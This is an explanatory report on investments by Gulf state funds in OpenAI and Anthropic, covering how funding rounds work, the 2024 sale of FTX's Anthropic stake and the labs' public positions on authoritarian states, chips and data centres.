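# Gulf State Money at OpenAI and Anthropic

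## The Gulf funds, the labs and three kinds of deal

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Leaders of both companies have argued that democracies, not authoritarian states, should lead in AI. Yet between 2024 and 2026 both companies took investment from funds owned by Gulf monarchies, and OpenAI also agreed to build a large computing site in Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The dispute over these decisions is about whether the companies are being hypocritical and what the money and the sites give to the governments behind them.

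A frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, has to spend money long before it earns any. Training a model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, with nothing to sell until it ends. Inference, which is running the finished model for users, needs still more chips. The lab has to reserve this compute (chips, data centres and electricity) well ahead, based on a guess about future revenue. Banks lend most readily against steady profits, which a fast-growing lab seldom has, so the lab raises money by selling shares. AI companies raised a record $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Three share sales made up $217 billion of that, one of $122 billion at OpenAI and two of $30 billion and $65 billion at Anthropic. Gulf state funds are among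 the few investors that can put several billion dollars at a time into one unlisted company.

### How a lab sells shares

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. Suppose a lab has 900 million shares and sells 100 million new ones at $100 each, raising $10 billion in cash. Its post-money valuation, which is the share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones, is $100 billion. The new investors together own 10% of the company, and a Gulf fund that supplied $1 billion of the $10 billion owns 1%.

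Now suppose an early employee sells 10 million of the old shares to the same fund at the same price. The fund pays another $1 billion and gets another 1%, but the money goes to the employee. This is a secondary sale, which changes who owns the lab but brings it no cash for chips or salaries.

The same arithmetic applies to real rounds. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at $965 billion. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) gives both valuations. If they are post-money figures, as announced valuations usually are, the buyers in the first round got about 7.9% of the company in total and those in the second about 6.7%. Any one fund's stake was smaller. A stake also shrinks as the company issues more shares in later rounds, unless its owner buys again, which is one reason the same investors keep returning.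 In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public.

### The funds and who directs them

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose managers answer to the state's rulers or government. The Gulf's funds grew out of oil and gas income. Four state investors come up in the dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic: two from Abu Dhabi, one from Qatar and one from Saudi Arabia.

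The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family. Abu Dhabi has most of the oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the federation's president. Two of his brothers chair the two Abu Dhabi investors.

MGX is the newer and more specialised of the pair. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi decided it needed a dedicated AI investment vehicle in 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. MGX launched in March 2024 with two founding partners, Mubadala, the emirate's large general investor, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company. Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above target, and MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that Abu Dhabi drew on outside investors for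 the first time in raising the fund.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs both MGX and G42. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) also lists the much older sovereign fund ADIA, the investment company ADQ and First Abu Dhabi Bank in his portfolio. The other seats at MGX overlap in the same way. The official notice of its first board meeting, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*, names Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, as vice-chair and lists Peng Xiao, who runs G42, among those attending. A lab that negotiates with MGX about shares and with G42 about data centres is therefore dealing with two companies chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. This does not by itself establish that MGX invests for security reasons, since an investor looking only for profit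 would also have wanted shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mubadala is older and far larger. The Abu Dhabi government founded and owns it, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mubadala Investment Company*. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad names Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice president, as Mubadala's chairman. The fund managed $385 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets proceeds and deployments in 2025*. Its holdings extend well beyond technology, but it invested $12.9 billion in AI and digitalisation in 2025. That was about a fifth of what all the world's state-owned investors spent in the field that year, based on figures in The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026).

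The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which put $4 billion into the same field, is the sovereign wealth fund of a much smaller state. QIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), a form in which sovereign funds report how well they follow a voluntary international code, describes the chain of command. QIA reports to a council chaired by the Amir, Qatar's hereditary ruler. The Amir appoints the board and the chief executive, and only he can decide to withdraw money. Doha News' *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026) reports that the board he named that year includes the ministers of finance and commerce and the minister of state for energy. QIA's size is less certain than Mubadala's. Universal Asset Owners' *Sovereign Wealth Funds* gives a range of outside estimates from $510 billion to $600 billion, which differ largely because they use different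 methods to value assets that seldom trade.

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is the largest of the four. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the country's government, chairs it. In its results for 2025, PIF (2026) reported more than $900 billion under management, up from $150 billion in 2015. Saba and Ramadan, in *Saudi PIF assets reach $910bln in 2025*, give a preliminary figure of $910 billion, well short of a target of $1.09 trillion.

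### What the governments want from AI

All these governments present their AI spending as preparation for a time when oil and gas bring in less. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan commits hundreds of billions of dollars to reducing the country's dependence on oil and gas income. PIF's managers describe its mandate as transforming the Saudi economy and earning financial returns. The fund launched a national AI company, HUMAIN, in 2025, and lists AI among its themes for investment abroad between 2026 and 2030.

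The UAE's ambition goes further than replacing income. Peng Xiao told a Dubai conference in October 2026 that the country had a chance to become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). The phrase is fairly literal, since a data centre turns electricity into a service that customers in other countries can buy over a cable. Abu Dhabi has energy, land and capital to spare, and owning part of the companies that make the models gives it a stake in another part of the same chain. MGX has bought into OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which compete with one another, so its returns do not depend on picking the winner. Its strategy also extends beyond moving chips to the Gulf. It has bought data centres abroad and plans up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French developer Mistral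 and the French state bank Bpifrance.

QIA's managers make the strongest claim to political neutrality, stating on a form the fund filled in about itself that it invests "on purely economic and financial basis without political considerations". The same form also lists developing Qatar's economy and steadying it in a crisis among the fund's tasks, and serving ministers sit on its board. Those tasks are compatible with seeking the best return on an American AI company, and the aims probably align most of the time. But the Amir could still put politics first, because he appoints everyone who could object.

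### Why critics call these governments authoritarian

Voters in Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia cannot remove the people who control these funds. All three countries have hereditary rulers and ban political parties, and none has a national legislature that could dismiss the government. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rated all three "Not Free" in the 2025 edition of its *Freedom in the World* survey. It gave Qatar 25 points out of 100, the UAE 18 and Saudi Arabia 9.

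The labs have applied the word "authoritarian" more readily to China than to the Gulf. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world faced a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI, and gave Russia and China as examples of the latter. In a May 2026 policy paper directed against the Chinese Communist Party, Anthropic wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objected that the paper left out Abu Dhabi, "a repressive and authoritarian monarchy" that owned part of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been blunter in a July 2025 memo to staff, conceding that Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators".

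For AI, the most relevant part of the record is surveillance, and the best-known case is ToTok, a free messaging app that spread quickly in the UAE in 2019. The country blocked voice and video calls on WhatsApp and Skype but not on ToTok, which gave residents a good reason to install it. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using the app to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. The report was based on the newspaper's own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment. A security researcher who analyzed the app for the newspaper found no hidden malware. The app asked for access to the microphone, camera, location and address book, as many apps do, and people agreed. Google and Apple removed it from their stores, and one of its creators denied that it was a spying tool.

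The public evidence of what happened to the data is thin, since the central claim rests on officials the newspaper did not name. The evidence on ownership is better. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, used corporate records to trace the chat app to G42 and to people around Sheikh Tahnoon. That link makes the 2019 story relevant to arguments about OpenAI, because G42 is now OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi.

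A better documented case is Project Raven, in which former American intelligence operatives worked for the UAE and broke into the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Reuters described it in January 2019, based on interviews with Lori Stroud, a former operative, and others who spoke anonymously. One target was Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner whom the authorities later imprisoned for ten years. In 2021 three of the Americans involved agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges in the United States.

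### Shares, data centres and services

"Gulf money" is a loose term for three kinds of deal the labs have made, each with different risks. A person can consistently accept one kind and reject another, and the argument in Amodei's memo depends on that distinction.

The simplest kind of deal is the sale of shares to a Gulf fund. The lab gets cash, and the fund gets a claim on the company's future value, plus any voting and information rights in the contract. The worry is that the sale enriches authoritarian rulers and gives them leverage over the lab. Outsiders can observe the enrichment much more easily than the leverage. An MGX spokesperson put the paper profit on the firm's Anthropic stake at about $20 billion at the closing share price on 19 November 2026, according to Varghese. MGX had not sold the shares, so the profit could change.

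Building compute in the Gulf is a different kind of deal. The main example is Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI, G42 and others announced in May 2025. Critics worry that the lab is handing strategic infrastructure to an authoritarian state, which controls the land, the power supply and the police around the chips. Some fear what the UAE might do with that control, while others fear that technology would pass through the country to China. American officials investigated the China concern. According to Outlook India's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, a CIA operative first conducted surveillance on G42 because of its Chinese links, and by June 2024 was advising Sheikh Tahnoon on what the company had to do to win Washington's trust.

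Another kind of deal is the sale of AI services to Gulf governments. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi and OpenAI signed agreements covering government services and education on 2 November 2026, after Altman met the emirate's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed. Schools and permit offices are ordinary customers, and the announced purposes are not sinister. But such sales could give a government better tools for repression, because a general-purpose model that can sort and summarise citizens' letters to a ministry can do the same with their intercepted messages. Much of the risk depends on what the contract forbids and whether the lab can see how officials use the system.

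The deals also differ in how easily a lab can reverse them. A lab can stop supplying a service that it runs on its own machines, though it might be sued. A data center in the Gulf is harder to reverse because the building and its chips stay there. Share sales are the hardest to reverse, even though they look like the most modest commitment because nothing physical moves to the Gulf. The lab has usually spent the money, and it normally cannot force an investor to sell.

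## Anthropic's position before July 2025 and its refusal of Saudi money

Sixteen months before Amodei's memo, Anthropic had to decide which Gulf governments it would accept as part-owners. FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling its Anthropic shares, so Anthropic would not receive the money. Anthropic's executives reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia, while a company owned by the Abu Dhabi government became the largest buyer. Over the next year or so, Anthropic set out its views on AI and authoritarian states, mostly in documents about chips and data centres. Whether the memo was a reversal depends on what the company had refused and opposed by then.

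### The sale of FTX's shares

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, put $500 million of the exchange's money into Anthropic in October 2021. FTX collapsed a year later, and a new chief executive, John Ray, began selling its remaining assets to repay customers. In February 2024 he asked a Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to sell the Anthropic shares, either at auction or privately. The shares amounted to 7.84% of the company, according to The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*, and would have been worth about $1.4 billion at its latest reported valuation of $18 billion. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) mentions another reported valuation of $15 billion, which would have made the stake worth more than $1 billion.

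Judge John Dorsey approved the plan on 22 February. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* describes opposition only from a lawyer who was worried about creditors' rights, and a change to the order's wording settled it. FTX's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told the court that FTX was selling the shares "as we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank".

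Anthropic did not run the sale of FTX's stake, but its founders had the right to reject a prospective investor, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which summarises reporting by the business channel CNBC. On 22 March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out taking money from the Saudis. One of its anonymous sources said that executives had cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*. The CNBC reporter Kate Rooney wrote in a post reproduced in CryptoRank's *AI Firm Anthropic Excludes Saudi Buyers for FTX Stake Deal* that Anthropic was "saying privately" that it would not accept money from PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. She added that the new investors under discussion included other sovereign wealth funds. Mubadala was still a possible buyer, according to CoinGape's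 *AI Firm Anthropic Excludes Saudi Buyers for FTX Stake Deal*.

FTX filed its list of buyers with the court that same Friday. About two dozen institutions had agreed to pay $884 million for most of the shares, CoinDesk (2024) reported. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a technology investor wholly owned by Mubadala, which the government of Abu Dhabi owns. ATIC agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, or about $30 each, which was 57% of the sale by value. The trading firm Jane Street took nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity took a little over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. If $30 a share corresponded to the $18 billion valuation, ATIC's stake was roughly 2.8% of Anthropic.

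### What the refusal cost Anthropic

This was a secondary sale, so all the proceeds went to FTX's estate and then to its creditors. Anthropic would have had the same amount of money whether PIF bought all the shares or none. If anyone lost money because of the refusal, it was probably FTX's creditors, since excluding a rich bidder can lower the price. Anthropic may have lost some Saudi goodwill that would have been useful in a later funding round, but that loss is more distant and uncertain than the loss from turning down a direct investment.

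This limits what the refusal can show about Anthropic's principles. A company with a firm rule against Saudi money would have refused it, but so would one with a mild preference against it or one that only wanted to avoid awkward headlines. Telling these apart would require seeing Anthropic turn down Saudi money it needed.

The refusal shows that Anthropic's executives cared who owned a few percent of the company, since they could have let the estate sell to the highest bidder. If CNBC's sources were right, the executives treated a minority shareholding as a matter of national security. This weakens the argument that a small stake gives a foreign government nothing worth worrying about, because the same argument would have applied to PIF.

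ATIC's purchase is more informative than the refusal of Saudi money. Anthropic had little to lose by blocking a buyer, so if it had objected in principle to Gulf monarchies as shareholders, it could easily have acted on that objection. Its founders had the right to reject ATIC and evidently did not use it. Rejecting ATIC might have been harder than discouraging PIF, however. PIF had not yet agreed to buy anything, whereas rejecting ATIC would have removed more than half the money from a sale that a court had approved for the benefit of FTX's creditors. The exact terms of the founders' right are also not public. Still, Mubadala's interest was known before the deal was final, and there is no report that Anthropic tried to discourage it.

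"National security" also does not clearly separate the two governments. Neither is democratic, and American officials were worried at the time about links between China and G42, Abu Dhabi's AI company. The executives may have had in mind the 2018 murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. American intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs PIF, had approved the operation that led to it. This is a guess, and the murder would be a reason to refuse one ruler's money rather than money from authoritarian states in general.

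### What an early buyer gained

Hussain Sajwani, the founder of the Dubai property group DAMAC, is a private businessman, not a state investor, but his purchase gives an idea of what the FTX shares were worth to their buyers. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that his chief investment officer rang him at 11:30 one night in 2024 to say they had a couple of hours to bid. DAMAC bought about 1.67 million shares for $50 million, which works out at $30 a share, the same price ATIC paid.

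In November 2026, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Sajwani said that his stake was worth around $3 billion. That included shares he had bought in every funding round since 2024, and he did not say how much he had spent altogether. Forbes valued the whole stake at $1.9 billion and attributed nearly three-quarters of it to the FTX purchase. On Forbes's figures, his original $50 million had grown 28-fold, to about $1.4 billion.

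Anthropic's valuation rose much faster than that, about 94-fold, from $18 billion to $1.7 trillion at the IPO. Sajwani's $50 million would have become $4.7 billion if Anthropic had issued no new shares, but it issued many, which shrank his share of the company. Dilution may not explain the whole gap between $4.7 billion and the Forbes estimate. DAMAC has not published the size of its holding, so outsiders cannot tell whether Forbes's or Sajwani's figure is closer.

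ATIC bought ten times as many shares as Sajwani at the same price. FTX's creditors received $500 million for them, and if ATIC kept them all, they would have been worth about $14 billion on the Forbes figures. Anthropic lost almost nothing by refusing Saudi money, but PIF may have missed a gain of billions of dollars, which nobody could have known in March 2024.

### "Machines of Loving Grace" on authoritarian states

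Critics of the memo usually start from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Amodei published in October 2024, seven months after the FTX sale. Most of the essay is about the good that powerful AI could do for health, the mind and poor countries, but the section on peace and governance is gloomier. Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by default, and thought it likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which he called major tools of the autocrat. He concluded that people who wanted AI to support individual rights would have to fight for that outcome.

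His central claim was that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world. His reasons were that authoritarian states might overpower democracies that fell behind, and that they might use AI to abuse their own citizens. The first reason applies mainly to large rivals such as China, but the second applies equally to a small, friendly monarchy.

To achieve this, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a growing number of other countries a share of the technology's benefits in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that helped other countries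 with civilian nuclear technology.

In this passage, Amodei opposed adversaries getting hold of the inputs to powerful AI. He did not discuss who should be allowed to own shares in an AI company. The UAE's place in the scheme is also unclear. It is an authoritarian state but an American partner, and Amodei could have seen it as one of the countries to win over with some of the benefits. But he wanted those countries to support a strategy to promote democracy in return, and an ordinary purchase of shares involves no such bargain. A reader could reasonably infer from the essay that Amodei would be uncomfortable with Abu Dhabi as a shareholder, but it would be a stretch to read it as a promise to refuse Abu Dhabi's investment.

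### Chips and data centres

Anthropic's policy work in the first half of 2025 was much more specific. In January, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the Wall Street Journal (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). Their main concern was China, which they said was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import advanced American chips. They wanted such countries to get the chips only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the biggest and most important AI data centres to stay in the United States and "its closest partners". They did not name any Gulf state or say whether the UAE counted as one of these partners.

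Amodei and Pottinger also answered the objection, often raised by supporters of Gulf data centres, that countries facing American restrictions will simply buy from China. They replied that Huawei's chips were much worse than Nvidia's and that China could barely meet its own demand. They pointed out that no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips existed outside China. If they were right, the United States could set strict conditions without losing buyers to China.

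Anthropic came closest to naming the Gulf in a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote that some authoritarian regimes were "already actively courting American AI companies with promises of abundant, low-cost energy". A footnote to that sentence cites two articles about data centres in the Middle East. The company objected to American developers moving model development to these countries or storing model weights there. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic feared that the host country could steal the technology or disrupt the site to coerce the developer. It preferred to make power easier to get in the United States, and suggested a target of 50 additional gigawatts for the American AI industry by 2027.

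The same submission left room for large data centres abroad. Anthropic proposed that any country at high risk of chip smuggling be required to sign an agreement with the American government before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. At the price Anthropic gave for Nvidia's H100, about $40 million for 1,700 chips, 50,000 chips would cost roughly $1.2 billion. The country would have to align its export controls with the American ones, take measures against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. None of the conditions concerned elections or human rights, so a Gulf monarchy could have met them all without becoming less authoritarian.

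In April Anthropic defended the Biden administration's rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could import, which the Trump administration was considering changing. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build the needed infrastructure both in the United States and overseas in the near term. This argument did not depend on the host country's politics, since a large data centre would come at the expense of one in America whether it was in Abu Dhabi or a friendly democracy. Anthropic warned that if data centres were built overseas instead, the industry could follow the same path as solar panels and batteries, which Americans developed and Chinese firms came to dominate.

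Anthropic asked for three changes to the rule in its short public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). It wanted tighter control over where chips went, through more scrutiny of small orders and more money for enforcement, but it also wanted countries with good data-centre security to be able to obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

In its April comment, Anthropic warned that some nations would offer hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to American companies that built on their territory, and again cited an article about the Middle East. But it saw a merit in the rule because foreign governments wanting large amounts of advanced compute would have to invest in American infrastructure instead. So Anthropic favoured foreign investment in the United States while opposing investment that drew data centres abroad. This position bears directly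 on the later dispute because buying part of an AI company, though different from paying for a data centre in Texas, also moves no chips to the Gulf.

The evidence that Anthropic lobbied directly against the Gulf deals is weaker than the written record of its position. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the UAE and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who had helped design the chip rule and was now advising Anthropic, opposed the agreement, according to a single unnamed source in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic declined to comment, and it is not clear whether Buchanan was acting for the company or for himself. Either way, White House officials were annoyed with Anthropic, partly because it was also lobbying against a bill that would stop states from regulating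 AI.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was more equivocal in public that month. He said that the United States should want data centres running on American chips in many countries. But if AI became as powerful as the labs expected, he said, those sites would be like "factories that can turn out both cars and tanks", and countries that had not previously been close to the United States would need especially careful inspection. This is a case for guarding Gulf data centres, and it is much milder than the opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East that Amodei attributed to Anthropic in his July memo.

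### Whether Anthropic had ruled out Gulf shareholders

None of these public statements promises to refuse Gulf shareholders. Amodei's essay is about which countries should lead in AI, and the article and the two government filings are about chips, weights and data centres. Anthropic's one refusal concerning shareholders was made in private and applied only to Saudi Arabia. When Amodei published his essay, a Mubadala subsidiary had already agreed to buy more than 16 million Anthropic shares.

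Those who saw the memo as a reversal generally relied on the essay. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the memo with the essay's passage about democracies setting the terms and calls the difference a shift. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, wrote that Anthropic had "previously accepted money" from entities associated with Gulf states. That would make the memo less of a change, but the claim is wrong about the FTX sale, in which ATIC paid the bankrupt exchange rather than Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) more carefully calls Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored".

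"Ignored" fits the known facts better than "refused". In 2024 Anthropic let a Gulf state company buy its shares from another shareholder, and in 2025 it decided to seek Gulf money for itself. This was a real change in conduct, and people who had read the essay had some reason to be surprised. But the company's stated policy on chips and data centres did not change. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published days after the memo, still warned about AI developers relocating overseas and objected to the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Selling shares to Abu Dhabi was hard to reconcile with the fear of authoritarian power that Amodei had expressed in his essay, but it did not contradict what Anthropic had told the White House in March, as training its models there would have.

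## Abu Dhabi's investments in OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI sold shares to MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, in October 2024, nine months before Amodei explained to his staff why Anthropic would seek Gulf investors. MGX has since bought more OpenAI shares several times and joined OpenAI in funding data centres in the United States. OpenAI's announcements do not give the amounts MGX paid, and some press accounts have overstated them.

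### The Charter and Altman's article

OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes how the company intends to pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that its main obligation is to put humanity's interests first. It also expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

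OpenAI's Charter does not rule out a state investor. Its promise about concentrated power concerns how people use AI, and owning 1% of a lab does not give a fund control over what the lab's models do. The clause on conflicts of interest is more relevant, because investors are stakeholders. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so he has an interest on both sides of OpenAI's data-centre deal in Abu Dhabi. But the Charter contains no test for when such an interest is serious enough to turn an investor away.

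Altman wrote more directly about authoritarian states in his Washington Post article of 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?" He described one future in which the United States and allied nations spread the benefits of AI, and another in which governments that did not share their values used it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He warned that authoritarian governments were willing to spend enormous amounts of money to catch up. If they took the lead, he expected them to spy on their own citizens, build new cyberweapons and force American companies to share user data.

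Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes four proposals from Altman. He wanted better security against the theft of model weights, many more American data centres and power plants, new international bodies to set norms for AI, and what he called commercial diplomacy. This last proposal included clarity about how Washington would apply export controls and foreign investment rules to AI, and it also covered which chips and training data companies could keep in data centres abroad. He evidently expected both money and computing capacity to cross borders.

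The UAE could fall on either side of Altman's division, because it is an American partner but also an authoritarian state. His article, like Amodei's essay three months later, is an argument about who should lead in AI, and a rule about shareholders would require a further step. But Altman left no room for a middle category, which makes that step harder to avoid.

### Altman's search for Gulf money

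The rules on exports and foreign investment mattered to Altman's own plans. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 and soon rehired him. In the weeks before the firing, he had been travelling to the Middle East to raise billions of dollars for a company that would make AI chips to compete with Nvidia's. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023) gives the project's code name as Tigris. One person with knowledge of the proposal told reporters that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his allies on the board disliked Altman's use of OpenAI's name to raise funds. They also worried that the new businesses might not share OpenAI's system of governance. The account does not mention any concern about the investors' politics.

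The plan then grew beyond one chip company. *Behind OpenAI’s audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), the Oman Observer's reprint of a New York Times report, draws on interviews with nine people close to the discussions. Altman originally wanted the UAE to pay for several chip plants, which can cost up to $43 billion each. He told executives at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, that his full plan would require 36 plants, additional data centres and $7 trillion. They thought this was absurd and began calling him a "podcasting bro". OpenAI also discussed putting data centres in the UAE, which had spare electricity, and talked to MGX about financing the infrastructure.

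Altman made at least four fundraising trips to the UAE, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal in about May 2024. GZERO Media noted that he reportedly discussed the chip venture with Sheikh Tahnoon. In February 2024, he suggested that the country could become a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, where companies try out new technology under experimental rules (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). He had been more cautious about the region in 2018, when he suspended his role on the advisory board of Neom, a planned Saudi city, until the facts about Jamal Khashoggi's disappearance were known.

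American officials could restrict such a venture in two ways. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023) reported that the committee had already told a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco to sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip startup that Altman had backed. The Commerce Department had also extended its export licensing rules for advanced chips to much of the Middle East in October 2023. Altman told some potential investors that he could not proceed without Washington's approval, according to a Bloomberg report published by TechCentral in February 2024.

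The officials worried mostly about China. Some people in the White House and Congress feared that infrastructure in the UAE would give China a back door to important technology. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42 because of its business with Chinese state entities. His letter also mentioned the G42 chief executive's links to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that develops spyware used on dissidents and journalists. But the Biden administration also encouraged some of these deals. In June 2023 the White House had invited executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to meet Sheikh Tahnoon, hoping that American companies would displace Chinese ones in the UAE. Officials cautioned Altman and other executives to protect their technology, and before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, officials obtained assurances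 that G42 would sell its Chinese holdings.

Objections to the UAE's own system of government came mainly from outside the administration. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, an AI security researcher in Paris, told the Post that anyone watching AI companies "team up with dictatorships" was right to be concerned, and pointed to the UAE's use of spyware. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in a widely read essay series in June 2024 that America must control the core infrastructure for AGI, "not some dictator in the Middle East". He also discussed the danger of placing computing clusters in the region in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Like Anthropic's objection in 2025, his was to clusters and would not automatically extend to a fund buying shares.

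OpenAI replied in February 2024 that its discussions about chips, energy and data centres had been productive, and promised to keep the US government informed. In September a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had ever considered projects worth trillions of dollars, and put the sum at hundreds of billions. The company said it was focused on building in America. At a White House meeting that month, Altman presented an OpenAI study called "Infrastructure Is Destiny", which proposed American data centres costing $100 billion each.

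Altman also warned at the time that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would. This directly addressed officials' worries about China, but not what the Emirati government itself might do with the infrastructure. Amodei and Pottinger disputed the warning's premise a few months later, arguing that Huawei had few good chips to offer. If infrastructure is destiny, as Altman argued, his original plan to build chip plants with Emirati money and data centres on Emirati land conflicted more with his article than the sale of a small stake in OpenAI did.

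### MGX's part in each deal

During these infrastructure talks, OpenAI was also raising money for itself. It had more than $3 billion in annual sales and was spending about $7 billion. One of the deals below financed data centres rather than OpenAI, and MGX's role in another is unclear.

| Date | Deal | Total | OpenAI's valuation | MGX's part | Cash for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New shares | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Investor, amount undisclosed | Yes |
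| January 2025 | US Stargate project | $500 billion planned | Not applicable | One of four initial equity funders, amount undisclosed | No, for data centres |
| March 2025 | New shares | $40 billion | $300 billion | Unclear | Yes |
| October 2025 | Secondary sale | $6.6 billion | About $500 billion | One of the lead buyers, amount undisclosed | No |
| March 2026 | New shares | $122 billion | $852 billion | Co-lead of a part worth about $10 billion, own amount undisclosed | Yes |

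MGX supplied less than half of the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in October 2024, though some outlets have wrongly credited it with the whole round. Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, led the round with $1.3 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion in Funds at $157 Billion Value* (2024) also gives figures for Microsoft (about $750 million), SoftBank ($500 million), Tiger Global ($350 million), and Altimeter and Coatue (about $250 million each). These six investors put in roughly $3.4 billion, which leaves $3.2 billion for MGX, Nvidia, Fidelity, Khosla Ventures and everyone else. Even the full $3.2 billion would have bought only about 2% of OpenAI at the announced $157 billion valuation, so MGX's share was presumably well below that.

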